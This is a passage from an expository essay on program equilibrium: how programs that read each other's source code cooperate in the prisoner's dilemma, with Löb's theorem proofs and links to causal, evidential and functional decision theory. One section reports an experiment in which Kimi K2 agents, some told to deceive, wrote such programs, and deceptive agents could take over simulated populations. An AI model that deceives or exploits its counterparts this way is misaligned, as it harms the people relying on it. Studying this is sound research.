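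But the result depends on which programs are on the list. Suppose the list also includes PatsyBot, which cooperates with DefectBot and defects against everything else. Against PatsyBot, DefectBot gets 3 and CliqueBot gets 0. If t is the credence that the opponent is PatsyBot, CliqueBot's advantage over DefectBot is 2c − 3t, which is positive only if c is greater than 1.5t.

PatsyBot would be a strange program to submit, because DefectBot does at least as well against each of these four programs, and better against DefectBot and PatsyBot. A programmer who trusts her opponent to avoid dominated programs can set t to 0, and then CliqueBot dominates DefectBot again.

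But this doesn't work if players may submit any program that can compare texts. For any two programs X and Y, the opponent might have submitted a program that cooperates with Y and defects against everything else. Against that program, Y gets at least 2 and X gets at most 0. So no program dominates any other, even weakly, and CDT neither requires nor rules out any program regardless of what the player believes. In the bare dilemma she could ignore her opponent's psychology, but here she has to estimate what the opponent submitted.

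To choose CliqueBot, she has to estimate how likely her opponent is to have submitted exactly the same text. Howard notes that extra spaces in one line are enough to make two self-recognizing programs defect against each other. Oesterheld gives another example on AXRP, in which one programmer writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other writes "if the programs are different, defect, else cooperate". Suppose a programmer thinks there is a 0.5 chance that her opponent submitted some version of CliqueBot, and that there are 100 equally likely ways to write it. Whichever version she picks has a 0.005 chance of matching her opponent's, and its expected payoff is only 0.01 higher than DefectBot's. A 1 in 300 chance that the opponent submitted PatsyBot would cancel that advantage.

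Oesterheld's remedy is for the players to talk first and agree on the exact program text to submit. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, a self-interested player who expects her opponent to keep an agreement to cooperate gains 1 by breaking it. But if the players agree to submit a particular CliqueBot and she expects her opponent to do so, breaking the agreement lowers her payoff from 2 to at most 0.

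### When FairBot is better than DefectBot

FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The next section explains how it finds such proofs. Two FairBots cooperate even if their programmers wrote them differently, so a programmer's credence that the opponent is a FairBot can cover many different source texts.

Suppose she thinks the opponent submitted FairBot with probability q, CooperateBot with probability r, and DefectBot otherwise.

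| Opponent's program | Probability | Payoff from submitting FairBot | Payoff from submitting DefectBot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FairBot | q | 2 | 0 |
| CooperateBot | r | 2 | 3 |
| DefectBot | 1 − q − r | 0 | 0 |

Duclaux and colleagues prove these outcomes for DupocBot, the version of FairBot with a limit on proof length, as long as the limit is high enough. The expected payoffs are

EU(FairBot) = 2q + 2r

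EU(DefectBot) = 3r

FairBot has a higher expected payoff than DefectBot exactly when 2q > r. It gains 2 by cooperating with another FairBot (probability q) and loses 1 by failing to exploit CooperateBot (probability r). The chance of meeting DefectBot doesn't matter, since either program gets 0 against it. With q = 0.3 and r = 0.2, the expected payoff is 1.0 for FairBot and 0.6 for DefectBot. With q = 0.1 and r = 0.5, it is 1.2 for FairBot and 1.5 for DefectBot, so a follower of CDT who had to choose between them would submit DefectBot.

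The values of q and r are the same in both lines. The programmer never reasons that her choice of FairBot makes it more likely that her opponent chose it too. A superrational player would add that step, which CDT forbids, but the calculation doesn't need it.

The programmer may also have better options than these two. Barasz and colleagues construct PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot and with itself but defects against CooperateBot. With the same beliefs about the opponent, PrudentBot's expected payoff is 2q + 3r, which is higher than DefectBot's whenever q is above 0. So the condition 2q > r only decides between FairBot and DefectBot. If PrudentBot is available, a follower of CDT with these beliefs should submit a conditional program even if she thinks FairBot is very unlikely. CliqueBot would not help her, because it defects against FairBot. FairBot then finds no proof that CliqueBot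 will cooperate and defects too, so CliqueBot gets 3r, the same as DefectBot.

### CDT allows mutual defection too

CDT therefore permits conditional cooperation, and recommends it to a programmer who has the right beliefs, but it doesn't guarantee that two causal reasoners will cooperate. If each is certain that the other submitted DefectBot, neither can get more than 0 with any program, so CDT permits both to submit DefectBot. It also permits CliqueBot and FairBot, which would also get 0. Slight uncertainty can upset this equilibrium. If a programmer divides her credence between the other having submitted DefectBot and one particular CliqueBot, submitting that CliqueBot is strictly better than submitting DefectBot, however little credence she gives it.

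Many equilibria lie between full cooperation and full defection. Tennenholtz's second theorem is that some program equilibrium produces each combination of strategies, including random ones, that gives every player at least as much as the others can hold her down to. In the prisoner's dilemma that minimum is 0. For example, both players could submit a program that, when the two texts match, always cooperates if it plays for the first player and cooperates half the time if it plays for the second. The first player then gets 0.5 and the second gets 2.5. If the first player submits anything else, the second player's program defects and the first player gets at most 0.

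Duclaux and colleagues use the same payoffs as the running example. They found all the equilibria for a library of eight programs, including those in which players choose programs at random. The equilibria fall into three groups. In the first group, the players always cooperate and get 2 each, and in the second they always defect and get 0. The third contains a single equilibrium in which the players randomize, both cooperate with probability 11/18, and each expects 1.5. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players submit DupocBot with probability at least 1/9.

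They also simulated populations in which programs that earn more than the average become more common. From every randomly drawn starting mix, the population of eight programs moved to full cooperation. This rule is much like the one that taught Kimi to defect against its copies, and neither uses evidential reasoning. The two rules lead to opposite results because a program that switches to defecting against DupocBot makes DupocBot defect, while Kimi's responses had no effect on the responses they played against.

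But learning doesn't always find the cooperative programs. Oesterheld and colleagues report that in experiments by Hutter (2020), programs that learned to respond as well as possible to each other failed to reach the cooperative equilibria. Their own learners had similar difficulty in a related game where each policy's only input is how similar the two policies are. A policy of cooperating with similar opponents is the best response to itself, but until the opponent has such a policy, any policy that defects does just as well, so learning doesn't favor the cooperative one.

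### Why CliqueBot looks superrational

CliqueBot cooperates only with its copies, so it resembles Hofstadter's superrational player, but the reasons for cooperating differ. A superrational player cooperates because of what her choice to cooperate implies about the other players. A programmer submits CliqueBot because an opposing CliqueBot will cooperate with that text and defect against any other.

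Suppose that the opponent's CliqueBot has been in the computer for ten years and that its programmer is dead. Nobody on the other side is reasoning about the game, and the programmer may have been nothing like the player. The player still gets 2 if she submits a copy of CliqueBot and at most 0 if she submits anything else.

Thinking alike can even leave programmers worse off. Howard describes two programs, P and Q, each of which recognizes the other but not itself. P and Q cooperate when they meet, but two copies of P defect. Two programmers who think so much alike that they both submit P will get 0 each, when they would have got 2 each if one of them had submitted Q.

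Programs like CliqueBot use a fixed rule to decide whether to cooperate. As Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, remarks, they don't calculate expected utilities. Any reasoning about whether the rule is a good one happens before anyone submits the program.

### What Howard, McAfee and Tennenholtz thought

Even so, Howard connected the two ideas. He began with an early version of the copy argument, which Anatol Rapoport put forward in 1966. Howard found it unusual, and preferred to stay out of "the murky waters of free will, determinism and backwards causation". He replaced the people with programs that can read each other, and wrote that Rapoport's argument then "becomes completely clear". At the end of the article he called his solution very reminiscent of Rapoport's.

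Howard's calculation, however, only counts points, and doesn't require any player's choice to be evidence about another's. His payoffs are 2 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. In a tournament with five copies of DefectBot and five of MIRROR, where each player meets every other player once, a DefectBot gets 1 in each of its nine games, for a total of 9. A MIRROR gets 2 in each of its four games against copies and 1 in each of its five games against DefectBots, for a total of 13. Unlike Rapoport's players, who only resemble each other, Howard's programs detect the resemblance and respond to it. This gives a causal reasoner a reason to cooperate conditionally, which Rapoport's argument did not provide.

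Howard also answers the objection that two players with the same program are really one individual and so face no dilemma. The programs could compare only the subroutine that handles the prisoner's dilemma and otherwise be completely different.

Howard also describes a program on a fast computer that simulates its slower opponent and then makes the move it predicts the opponent will make. He says that the slow program effectively faces Newcomb's problem, and that it does best to cooperate despite the dominance argument. But the slow program's programmer writes it before the simulation runs, like the agent who hears about Newcomb's boxes a day early. By making her program cooperate, she causes the fast program to cooperate too, and gets 2 in the running payoffs rather than the 0 she would get by making it defect. She needs no evidential reasoning to make this choice, whatever one thinks about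 a slow program that could still choose.

Just before his article went to press, Howard learned that R. P. McAfee had found the same result independently in an unpublished 1984 article, *Effective Computability in Economic Decisions*. Barasz and colleagues, who call the program CliqueBot, confirm that both men used it. It is less clear whether McAfee had superrationality in mind. Filan asked Oesterheld on AXRP whether the idea of cooperating with copies had inspired these early programs. Oesterheld didn't know, though he remembered that some later papers on program equilibrium cite superrationality.

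Tennenholtz describes his model as a rigorous way to implement the conditional moves that Howard and Danielson had discussed. It gives a precise meaning to "I will cooperate if you will cooperate." In *Program equilibrium—a program reasoning approach*, van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013) credit Howard with the idea and Tennenholtz with formalizing it further. They likewise say the idea is appealing because each prisoner would like to make her commitment depend on the other's, and programs let her do so. On this account, CliqueBot compares texts because that is an easy way to state a condition. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that several other program equilibria do not depend on similarity.

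Barasz and colleagues see a closer connection to the disputes about decision theory. They say that their results support some of the intuitions behind superrationality, that the dilemma with exchanged source code is analogous to Newcomb's problem, and that alternatives to CDT and EDT inspired their work. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI cooperation is already studied in academia as "program equilibrium"* calls cooperation with an identical agent a simple special case of updateless decision theory, a close relative of FDT. All of this is compatible with the causal argument. A theory can inspire and recommend a result without being needed to justify it. The analogy with Newcomb's problem is also good, but for the programmer it is an analogy with the early choice, on which the theories agree.

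### Language models as programmers

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models write programs for games of this kind. They first tested how well models could read such code. They asked the models whether each of 239 repeated prisoner's dilemma strategies from a public library would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88.0% of the time when they removed the comments and masked the class names, and 84.2% of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Models in general did worse on strategies that use random numbers.

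In the main experiment, pairs of agents built on the model Kimi K2 wrote Python programs that received each other's source code. Each pair of programs played ten rounds of the dilemma, with payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator. Each agent then saw its opponent's code and the history of play and wrote a new program, for ten generations in all. The experimenters ran each pairing ten times. They told some agents only to maximize their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to use deception where it helped.

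To find out whether the programs were conditioning on code, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner traced how the opponent's source code flowed through each program and into its decisions. The programs used the opponent's code most in the first generation and much less after that. In the prisoner's dilemma they also became simpler, as the agents settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The agents still used each other's code when they rewrote their programs between generations. Another model, acting as a judge, classified only 9.9% of their later strategic responses as independent of the opponent's previous program. But within a game, the programs came to respond mainly to the history of moves.

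The experimenters then used the average payoffs to simulate how a mixed population of the three kinds of agent would evolve. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative agents or the deceptive ones could take over and remain stable. In the Coin Game, where players move around a grid and can take their opponent's coins, the plain payoff maximizers always displaced the other two.

So the models reached reciprocity mostly through repeated play, and the experiment provides little evidence about whether they would submit something like CliqueBot or FairBot in a one-shot game. Tit-for-tat needs a previous move to copy, whereas a program with only one move can respond only to its opponent's code. Newer models should be better equipped for the one-shot game, because agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable models wrote most of the 159,000 lines of machine-checked mathematics in which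 Duclaux and colleagues work out how such programs play against one another.

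## How cooperating programs reach their decision

A programmer who submits a conditional program for causal reasons treats it as a fixed rule. A defender of EDT or FDT could object that she avoids non-causal reasoning only because her program does it for her. This objection is weak for CliqueBot, which only compares two texts. But a program that cooperates with opponents written differently from itself has to determine what the opponent will do, while the opponent is doing the same. Such a program can search for a proof that the opponent cooperates, simulate the opponent, or search for a proof that the opponent cooperates if the program itself does.

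### FairBot and Löb's theorem

FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will. When two FairBots meet, both cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit the proof of this result to Vladimir Slepnev. Most people expect both programs to defect, because each needs a proof about a program that is also searching for one, and it seems that both searches should fail. Andrew Critch reports in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen try the question got it wrong at first, himself included.

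It relies on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Peano arithmetic, or PA, is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Since a number can encode a proof, sentences of PA can be about PA's own proofs. Let □φ be the sentence "PA has a proof of φ". Löb's theorem is then:

If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

By Löb's theorem, PA can prove □φ → φ (if PA proves φ, then φ is true) only for sentences φ that it can already prove. As Levine notes in *Math for AI Safety* (2026), when φ is a contradiction, the theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: if PA proves its own consistency, it also proves a contradiction.

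Now let A be the sentence "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2", and let B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1".

1. If PA has a proof of A, FairBot 2 will find it and cooperate. So □A → B, and likewise □B → A.
2. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of A and a proof of B. So □(A and B) → (A and B).
3. PA can prove step 2, because it follows from the code of the two programs.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".
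5. So both searches succeed, and both programs cooperate.

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, explain how this avoids an endless regress. The proof of Löb's theorem uses a self-referential sentence Ψ: "If PA proves this sentence, both programs cooperate." Suppose PA proves Ψ. Then PA can also prove that it proves Ψ, and from these two results it can prove that both programs cooperate. The programs find that proof and cooperate. So if PA proves Ψ, both programs cooperate, which is what Ψ states. This argument is therefore a proof of Ψ, so both programs cooperate.

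FairBot decides by predicting what its opponent will do, whereas a superrational player considers what its own cooperation would indicate. FairBot is also unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. As long as PA proves only true sentences, a proof that the opponent will cooperate guarantees that it will.

The result depends on which statement the program tries to prove. CupodBot is FairBot with the two actions swapped, so it defects if it can prove that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. The same argument with the actions swapped shows that two CupodBots defect against each other, even though CupodBot looks nicer than FairBot because it cooperates by default. As Oesterheld remarks on AXRP, "cooperate" and "defect" are only labels in the logic, so the programmer has to make the program try to prove the good outcome.

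Duclaux and colleagues used this symmetry to determine what happens when CupodBot meets DupocBot, the version of FairBot with a limit on proof length. Swapping the actions turns each program into the other, so the two must make opposite moves. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must defect while CupodBot cooperates. DupocBot gets 3, and CupodBot gets −1.

### Limiting the length of proofs

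FairBot as described isn't a practical program, because a search through all possible proofs may never end. DupocBot checks only proofs of up to k characters and defects unless it finds one showing that its opponent cooperates. If k is too small, it defects even against CooperateBot, because the proof that CooperateBot cooperates is longer than k characters. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that two DupocBots cooperate once k is large enough.

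Critch's argument assumed that a proof system can verify its own proofs with work proportional to their length. Duclaux and colleagues replaced this assumption with a proof, for one system, that the work grows no faster than a sixteenth-degree polynomial in the length, which is still slow enough for the argument to hold. That proof takes up about 96,000 lines, more than half of their machine-checked mathematics.

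Nobody knows how large k has to be. The argument shows that some threshold exists but doesn't give a number, and Levine lists finding one as an open problem. Running time is a separate difficulty, because a program that tries every string in alphabetical order needs time exponential in the length of the proof. But Critch and colleagues point out that the theorem holds for any search order. If both programs try the proof of their own cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second.

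### Cooperating by simulation

A program could also determine its opponent's move by running the opponent's code. The obvious version gives the opponent the first program's code as input and copies the resulting move. But if both players submit this program, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this with a random choice. His program, ε-grounded FairBot, cooperates with a small probability ε without simulating its opponent. Otherwise it simulates the opponent and copies its move. When two of these programs meet, each level of simulation has probability ε of being the last. The average number of simulations is (1 − ε)/ε, or 99 if ε is 0.01. The last program in the chain cooperates and all the others copy that move, so both players' programs are certain to cooperate. Oesterheld compares this to tit-for-tat,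 with levels of simulation replacing the rounds of the repeated game.

The opponent's programmer also has a reason to make her program cooperate. Suppose it cooperates with probability p when it faces ε-grounded FairBot, which then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. In the running payoffs, a player gains 3 if the other side cooperates and loses 1 if her own side does. So the opponent's expected payoff is

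3[ε + (1 − ε)p] − p = 3ε + p(2 − 3ε)

If ε is less than 2/3, this payoff increases with p, so the best reply is to always cooperate and get 2. With ε = 0.1, a program that always defects gets 0.3, and one that cooperates half the time gets 1.15. If ε is exactly 2/3, every p gives 2, so always cooperating is still a best reply. If ε is greater than 2/3, always defecting is better, and with ε = 0.8 it gets 2.4.

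Unlike FairBot, this program is slightly exploitable. Against DefectBot, it cooperates with probability ε, so its expected payoff is −ε. But it can handle opponents that are hard to prove anything about, such as large neural networks, as long as it can run them.

Simulation becomes harder with more players. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) considers an ε-grounded program that simulates two opponents instead of one. Each simulation then starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. With ε = 0.1 that is 1.8, so the number of simulations tends to grow and the programs may never finish. A program could instead simulate one opponent chosen at random, but then it can't distinguish an opponent that defected first from one that was punishing the third player.

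Their solution works if all the programs receive the same sequence of random numbers. Each program uses the sequence to determine which round of an imaginary repeated game it is in. It then simulates all the players in earlier rounds only, so the process must end. The solution can support any combination of payoffs that is possible in the game and gives each player more than the others can limit her to.

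Without shared random numbers, some of these outcomes are out of reach. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, three pirates get 10 gold pieces each if they all cooperate. A lone defector gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. If two pirates hire lawyers, all three get 9, whatever the third does, but one lawyer alone can't stop a defector. Suppose one pirate's program defects with probability 3/4, using a random number that stays the same throughout any one opponent's simulations. The other two programs each detect a defection with probability 3/4, independently of each other, so both hire lawyers only 9/16 of the time. The deviating pirate averages 10.75, which beats the 10 from cooperating. Cooper and colleagues show that, under mild conditions on when programs halt, no programs relying on simulation alone can make full cooperation an equilibrium in this game without shared random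 numbers. In the two-player prisoner's dilemma, ε-grounded FairBot is enough to do so.

### Proving a conditional

Critch and colleagues also describe CIMCIC ("Cooperate If My Cooperation Implies Cooperation from the opponent"). It searches for a proof, up to a length limit, of the sentence "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates", and defects if it doesn't find one. The "if" is a material conditional, so the sentence is false only when CIMCIC cooperates and its opponent defects. CIMCIC therefore needs to prove less than FairBot, which must prove that the opponent cooperates.

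Two copies of CIMCIC cooperate, because each can prove that if it cooperates, the other will too. The programs are identical, so both halves of that statement are the same, and it is as easy to prove as "if it rains, it rains". If the programs differ only in spacing or the order of their instructions, the proof is slightly longer.

CIMCIC is unexploitable too. It cooperates only if it has proved that its opponent cooperates if it does. So whenever CIMCIC cooperates, its opponent must cooperate as well.

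### Do the designs cooperate with one another?

Programmers don't have to agree on one of these designs for their programs to cooperate. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that FairBot, ε-grounded FairBot and CIMCIC all cooperate with one another, and that any pair of them is a program equilibrium if ε is at most 2/3. None of them cooperates with CliqueBot, whose users have to agree on a text.

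For example, suppose FairBot meets ε-grounded FairBot. If there is a proof that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, FairBot finds it and cooperates. ε-grounded FairBot then cooperates too, because it either cooperates anyway or copies FairBot's move. So if ε-grounded FairBot provably cooperates, it does cooperate. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof, and both programs cooperate. CIMCIC doesn't need Löb's theorem against ε-grounded FairBot, because "if I cooperate, it cooperates" follows directly from the opponent's code.

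PrudentBot, the program that also exploits CooperateBot, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent would defect against DefectBot. ε-grounded FairBot fails this test because it cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld therefore relaxed the test to "defects with probability at least θ", where θ is no more than 1 − ε. With that change, PrudentBot cooperates with all three designs.

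These results are for unlimited proof searches, and PrudentBot may lose its advantages when proofs have a maximum length. To show that FairBot would defect against DefectBot, PrudentBot has to prove that FairBot's search fails. Duclaux and colleagues found that whether such a proof fits within the same limit depends on an open problem in logic. PrudentBot cooperates with DupocBot, CIMCIC and its own copies if the proof fits, and defects against all of them if it doesn't. So we don't yet know whether PrudentBot would do better than FairBot on a real computer.

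### What the programs leave out

Like CliqueBot, FairBot, ε-grounded FairBot and CIMCIC do not maximize expected utility. Their code contains no payoffs, and they do not estimate how likely the opponent is to cooperate. The ε in ε-grounded FairBot is the probability of a random event inside the program. If the payoff for mutual defection were 10 instead of 0, all three would still cooperate with their copies.

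A programmer can still calculate the effects of submitting these programs. The first three columns below show her expected payoff, and the last shows DefectBot's payoff against her program.

| Program submitted | Against a copy | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | DefectBot's payoff against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **ε-grounded FairBot** | 2 | 2 | −ε | 3ε |
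| **CIMCIC** | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose she considers ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.1, and thinks the opponent has submitted the same program with probability 0.3, CooperateBot with probability 0.2 and DefectBot with probability 0.5. Submitting ε-grounded FairBot then has an expected payoff of 0.6 + 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.95, compared with 0.09 + 0.6 = 0.69 for DefectBot. As in the earlier calculation for FairBot, these probabilities don't depend on which program she submits, so CDT recommends ε-grounded FairBot over DefectBot. CIMCIC has the same payoffs as FairBot against these opponents, so it is preferable to DefectBot under the same condition. Because the designs cooperate with one another, she can add up her credences for all of them, instead of counting only her credence that the opponent submitted the same design as hers.

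All three programs cooperate with CooperateBot, which gives them a payoff 1 lower than if they had defected. On AXRP, Filan says he would like a program to check whether its opponent would cooperate even against a defector, and to defect if so. Oesterheld agrees that this would be desirable, but cautions that a player might choose at random between CooperateBot and a program that cooperates only with those who cooperate with CooperateBot. Anyone who exploits CooperateBot would then lose the second program's cooperation.

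### The conditional in CIMCIC

The objection that the program now does the non-causal reasoning is most plausible for CIMCIC. CIMCIC cooperates because of a link between its move and its opponent's, even though its cooperation doesn't cause the opponent's. Each program's move depends on the other's code, not on the other's actual move. Against a copy, the link is the one Hofstadter claimed exists between players who reason alike, which is that they will choose alike. Barasz and colleagues think that questions such as "what would they do if I did this" are the essence of the problem, and that provability offers a framework for answering them.

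But CDT evaluates the submission of a program by its effects, and the type of conditional inside the program doesn't change them. Duclaux and colleagues found that CIMCIC makes the same move as DupocBot against every program in their library of eight, though DupocBot's test contains no conditional about its own action. A programmer choosing between the two for a game against those eight programs would have no reason to prefer either. Like a follower of CDT who binds herself to take one box, she can adopt a rule that CDT wouldn't recommend at the moment of action.

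This reply assumes that someone has written a rule for the prisoner's dilemma in advance. A general-purpose agent has to derive its action from the payoffs and the opponent's code. To do so, it needs conditionals such as "if I cooperate, I get 2" and "if I defect, I get 0", and some account of what makes them true. Material conditionals are enough for CIMCIC, but they can lead an agent that compares its options to choose badly.

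### Spurious proofs

Suppose such an agent faces CooperateBot. It goes through a list of possible pairs of payoffs, one for cooperating and one for defecting. It acts on the first pair that it can prove, by choosing the action with the higher payoff. The correct pair is 2 for cooperating and 3 for defecting, but suppose the first pair on the list is this one:

"If I cooperate, I get 2, and if I defect, I get 0."

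Suppose the agent finds a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) of the sentence "If the agent cooperates, it gets 2, and if it defects, it gets 0." It will cooperate, because 2 is more than 0, and it will get 2, so the first half of the sentence is true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't defect, and a material conditional is true when its "if" clause is false. So if the sentence is provable, it is true. PA can prove this from the agent's code, so by Löb's theorem PA proves the sentence. The agent finds the proof and cooperates with CooperateBot, although it could have had 3 by defecting.

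The agent's conclusion is true, but the proof is spurious because it doesn't show what would have happened if the agent had defected. It shows only that the agent won't defect, which is true because the agent acts on the proof. Researchers call this the five-and-ten problem, after a version in which an agent takes a $5 bill instead of a $10 bill because it has proved that taking the $10 would be worth nothing.

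A program that Critch and colleagues designed has the same fault. DIMCID defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and otherwise cooperates. They meant it to protect itself against exploiters, and their answer to an easy exercise was that it cooperates with CooperateBot. Duclaux and colleagues proved that it defects against every program, just as DefectBot does, if its limit on proof length is high enough. If DIMCID finds a proof of the conditional, it defects, which makes "I cooperate" false and the conditional true. By Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists, whatever the opponent's code contains. So DIMCID can prove the conditional even when its opponent is CooperateBot, and it defects.

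CIMCIC avoids this because it cooperates when it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Its cooperation makes the first part of that conditional true, so the conditional can be true only if the opponent cooperates too. CIMCIC also cannot find a short proof that it will defect. Such a proof would establish the same conditional, so CIMCIC would cooperate and the proof's conclusion would be false.

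A designer could give the general-purpose agent similar protection by adding a rule that it immediately takes any action it can prove it won't take. PA can prove from CooperateBot's code that the agent gets 3 if it defects. If PA could also prove that the agent gets 0 if it defects, PA could prove that the agent won't defect. The rule would then make the agent defect, so PA would have proved something false. Therefore, if PA proves only truths and the agent can search all proofs, the spurious proof no longer exists. The rule blocks bad proofs, but it doesn't specify what "if I defect" should mean against an opponent that has predicted the agent from its code.

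CDT and FDT offer explanations that differ on whether the prediction would change if the action did. A programmer who has to build one of them into her agent can choose between them on causal grounds. If the opponent's program cooperates only with agents that reason according to FDT, she should, according to CDT, build an FDT agent.

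## Choosing an action after the source code has been read

The programmer who submits FairBot makes one choice and then has nothing left to decide. Now suppose that the player is itself the program: a general-purpose agent whose source code the opponent reads, and which works out what to do when it has to act. Three things happen in order:

1. Someone fixes the agent's code.
2. The opponent reads the code and settles on a move.
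3. The agent deliberates and acts.

As in the program game, whoever chooses the code can affect both players' moves. But by the time the agent acts, its code has already been read, so it can affect only its own move. An agent that follows CDT therefore faces the ordinary prisoner's dilemma again and defects.

An opponent that can analyze a CDT agent's code can predict that the agent will defect. FairBot will find no proof that the agent cooperates, so it will defect too. Another CDT agent will defect without needing to predict anything. The original agent gets 0 in both games, although a FairBot in its place would have got 2 against FairBot.

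A program can have unchangeable code and still not be bound to cooperate. The CDT agent's code can't change, but every time it runs, it compares the two actions while treating the opponent's move as given. CliqueBot also acts after its opponent has read its code, but that code has no step that compares payoffs, so it never revises its choice.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

A puzzle from the philosopher Derek Parfit has the same order of events. A traveler is stranded in the desert without money. A selfish driver, who is very good at predicting people, will take her to town only if he expects her to pay him when they arrive. Once they are in town, he can't make her pay.

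Suppose a driver will rescue a stranded hitchhiker only if he predicts that she will pay him once they reach town. The rescue is worth 3 to her and the fare costs her 1. She gets 2 if she is someone who will pay, and 0 if she isn't, because the driver leaves her behind. But once she is in town, she gets 3 by walking away and only 2 by paying. Similarly, once an opponent has read an agent's source code and decided to cooperate, the agent gets 3 by defecting and only 2 by cooperating.

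CDT recommends that the hitchhiker walk away without paying. EDT does too, because she already knows that the driver has brought her to town, and paying would give her no further evidence of it. FDT recommends paying, because the driver's prediction depends on the decision procedure she is now using. Yudkowsky and Soares count the case among their main arguments for FDT, since a driver who predicts well will leave followers of CDT and EDT in the desert.

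EDT therefore gives a different answer here than it gave for the twins. If an agent has read the opponent's code and worked out the opponent's move, its own choice is no further evidence about that move, so EDT recommends defecting.

In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld illustrates this with a version of Hofstadter's game played by post. A player is about to mail her "C" when a postal worker, whose predictions are almost always right, tells her that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. Her choice is no longer useful evidence about theirs, so EDT now recommends defecting, as it would if she had been told that everyone else was cooperating. The postal worker gives every player a similar forecast, so most of them defect, and they end up worse off than they would have been without the forecasts. Two EDT agents that can predict each other from their code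 have the same problem.

### Three ways out

There are three ways for such an agent to get 2 instead of 0 against an opponent like FairBot.

| | What has to happen first | What picks the action | Which opponents it works on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Delegating** | The agent hands its move to a program such as FairBot | The program, by a fixed rule | Those that read the program |
| **Modifying oneself** | The agent replaces its own decision rule | The agent, by its new rule | Those that read the agent after the change |
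| **Holding FDT or updateless decision theory** | Nothing | The agent, by the rule it always had | Also those that read the agent long ago |

An agent that delegates its move to a program is in the programmer's position, so the analysis of CDT and program games applies to it. The delegation must also be irrevocable. Otherwise, an agent following CDT would override the program and defect, and an opponent that had read the agent's and the program's source code would expect this.

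Modifying oneself is more general, because a single change can cover many games. In Oesterheld's example, an agent who follows CDT and doesn't care about copies of herself learns that a powerful being will make 19 of them overnight. The next day, all twenty will play a game in which each player either gives every other player $2,000 or takes $5,000 for herself. If the agent does nothing before she is copied, all twenty will defect and get $5,000 each. But she has a book on how to commit oneself to an action by self-hypnosis. The copies will inherit her disposition, so hypnotizing herself to cooperate causes them to cooperate too, and she gets $38,000.

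She doesn't have to do this separately for every game she might meet. Oesterheld describes a broader change that CDT would also recommend: in any situation she faces from now on, she does whatever she would have committed herself today to do in it.

### Why the date of the change matters

The new rule covers only predictions that the agent can still affect on the day it adopts the rule. If a CDT agent modifies itself on Monday and plays two games on Wednesday, the rule covers the prediction of an opponent who reads its code on Tuesday, but not that of an opponent who read it on Sunday.

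On Monday the agent can still affect what the Tuesday reader will find. Under CDT, the agent should become one that cooperates in that game, because it then gets 2 instead of 0. But the Sunday reader has already finished reading, so becoming an agent that cooperates with it would lower the agent's payoff by 1 without changing the reader's move. Under CDT, the agent should therefore keep defecting in that game.

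If the Sunday reader could foresee Monday's change, it would also have foreseen that the change wouldn't apply to its own game, so it will still defect and the agent will get 0. An FDT agent would cooperate in both games and get 2 from each, assuming both opponents cooperate with agents they expect to cooperate.

An agent that won't be able to tell the two kinds of opponent apart has to treat them alike. Suppose a share b of its opponents will read the code after the change. By becoming a cooperator, the agent loses 1 in every game and gains 3 in games against those opponents, so the change is worthwhile when 3b > 1, or b > 1/3.

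*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) mentions an extreme case in which Newcomb's predictor relies on the agent's DNA at birth. The prediction is in the past throughout her life, so CDT never recommends committing to one box. The designer of a software agent may be able to avoid this problem, because she can choose the agent's decision rule before anyone has read any version of its code.

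### Updateless decision theory

FDT deals with the Sunday reader by treating its prediction as something that depends on the agent's procedure. Updateless decision theory (UDT) reaches the same answer by a different route. It evaluates policies, where a policy assigns an action to each thing the agent might observe. The agent picks the policy π that maximizes

Σ P(w) × U(π, w)

and then does whatever that policy assigns to what it has actually observed. The sum runs over the ways w that the world might be, and P(w) is the agent's prior probability, from before it made the observation.

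Suppose the opponent cooperates only if it can tell that the agent will cooperate in return. The agent gets 2 with the policy "cooperate if I find that the opponent cooperates, and otherwise defect", and 0 with the policy "always defect". So a UDT agent adopts the first policy, finds that the opponent cooperates, and cooperates, even though defecting would now get it 3.

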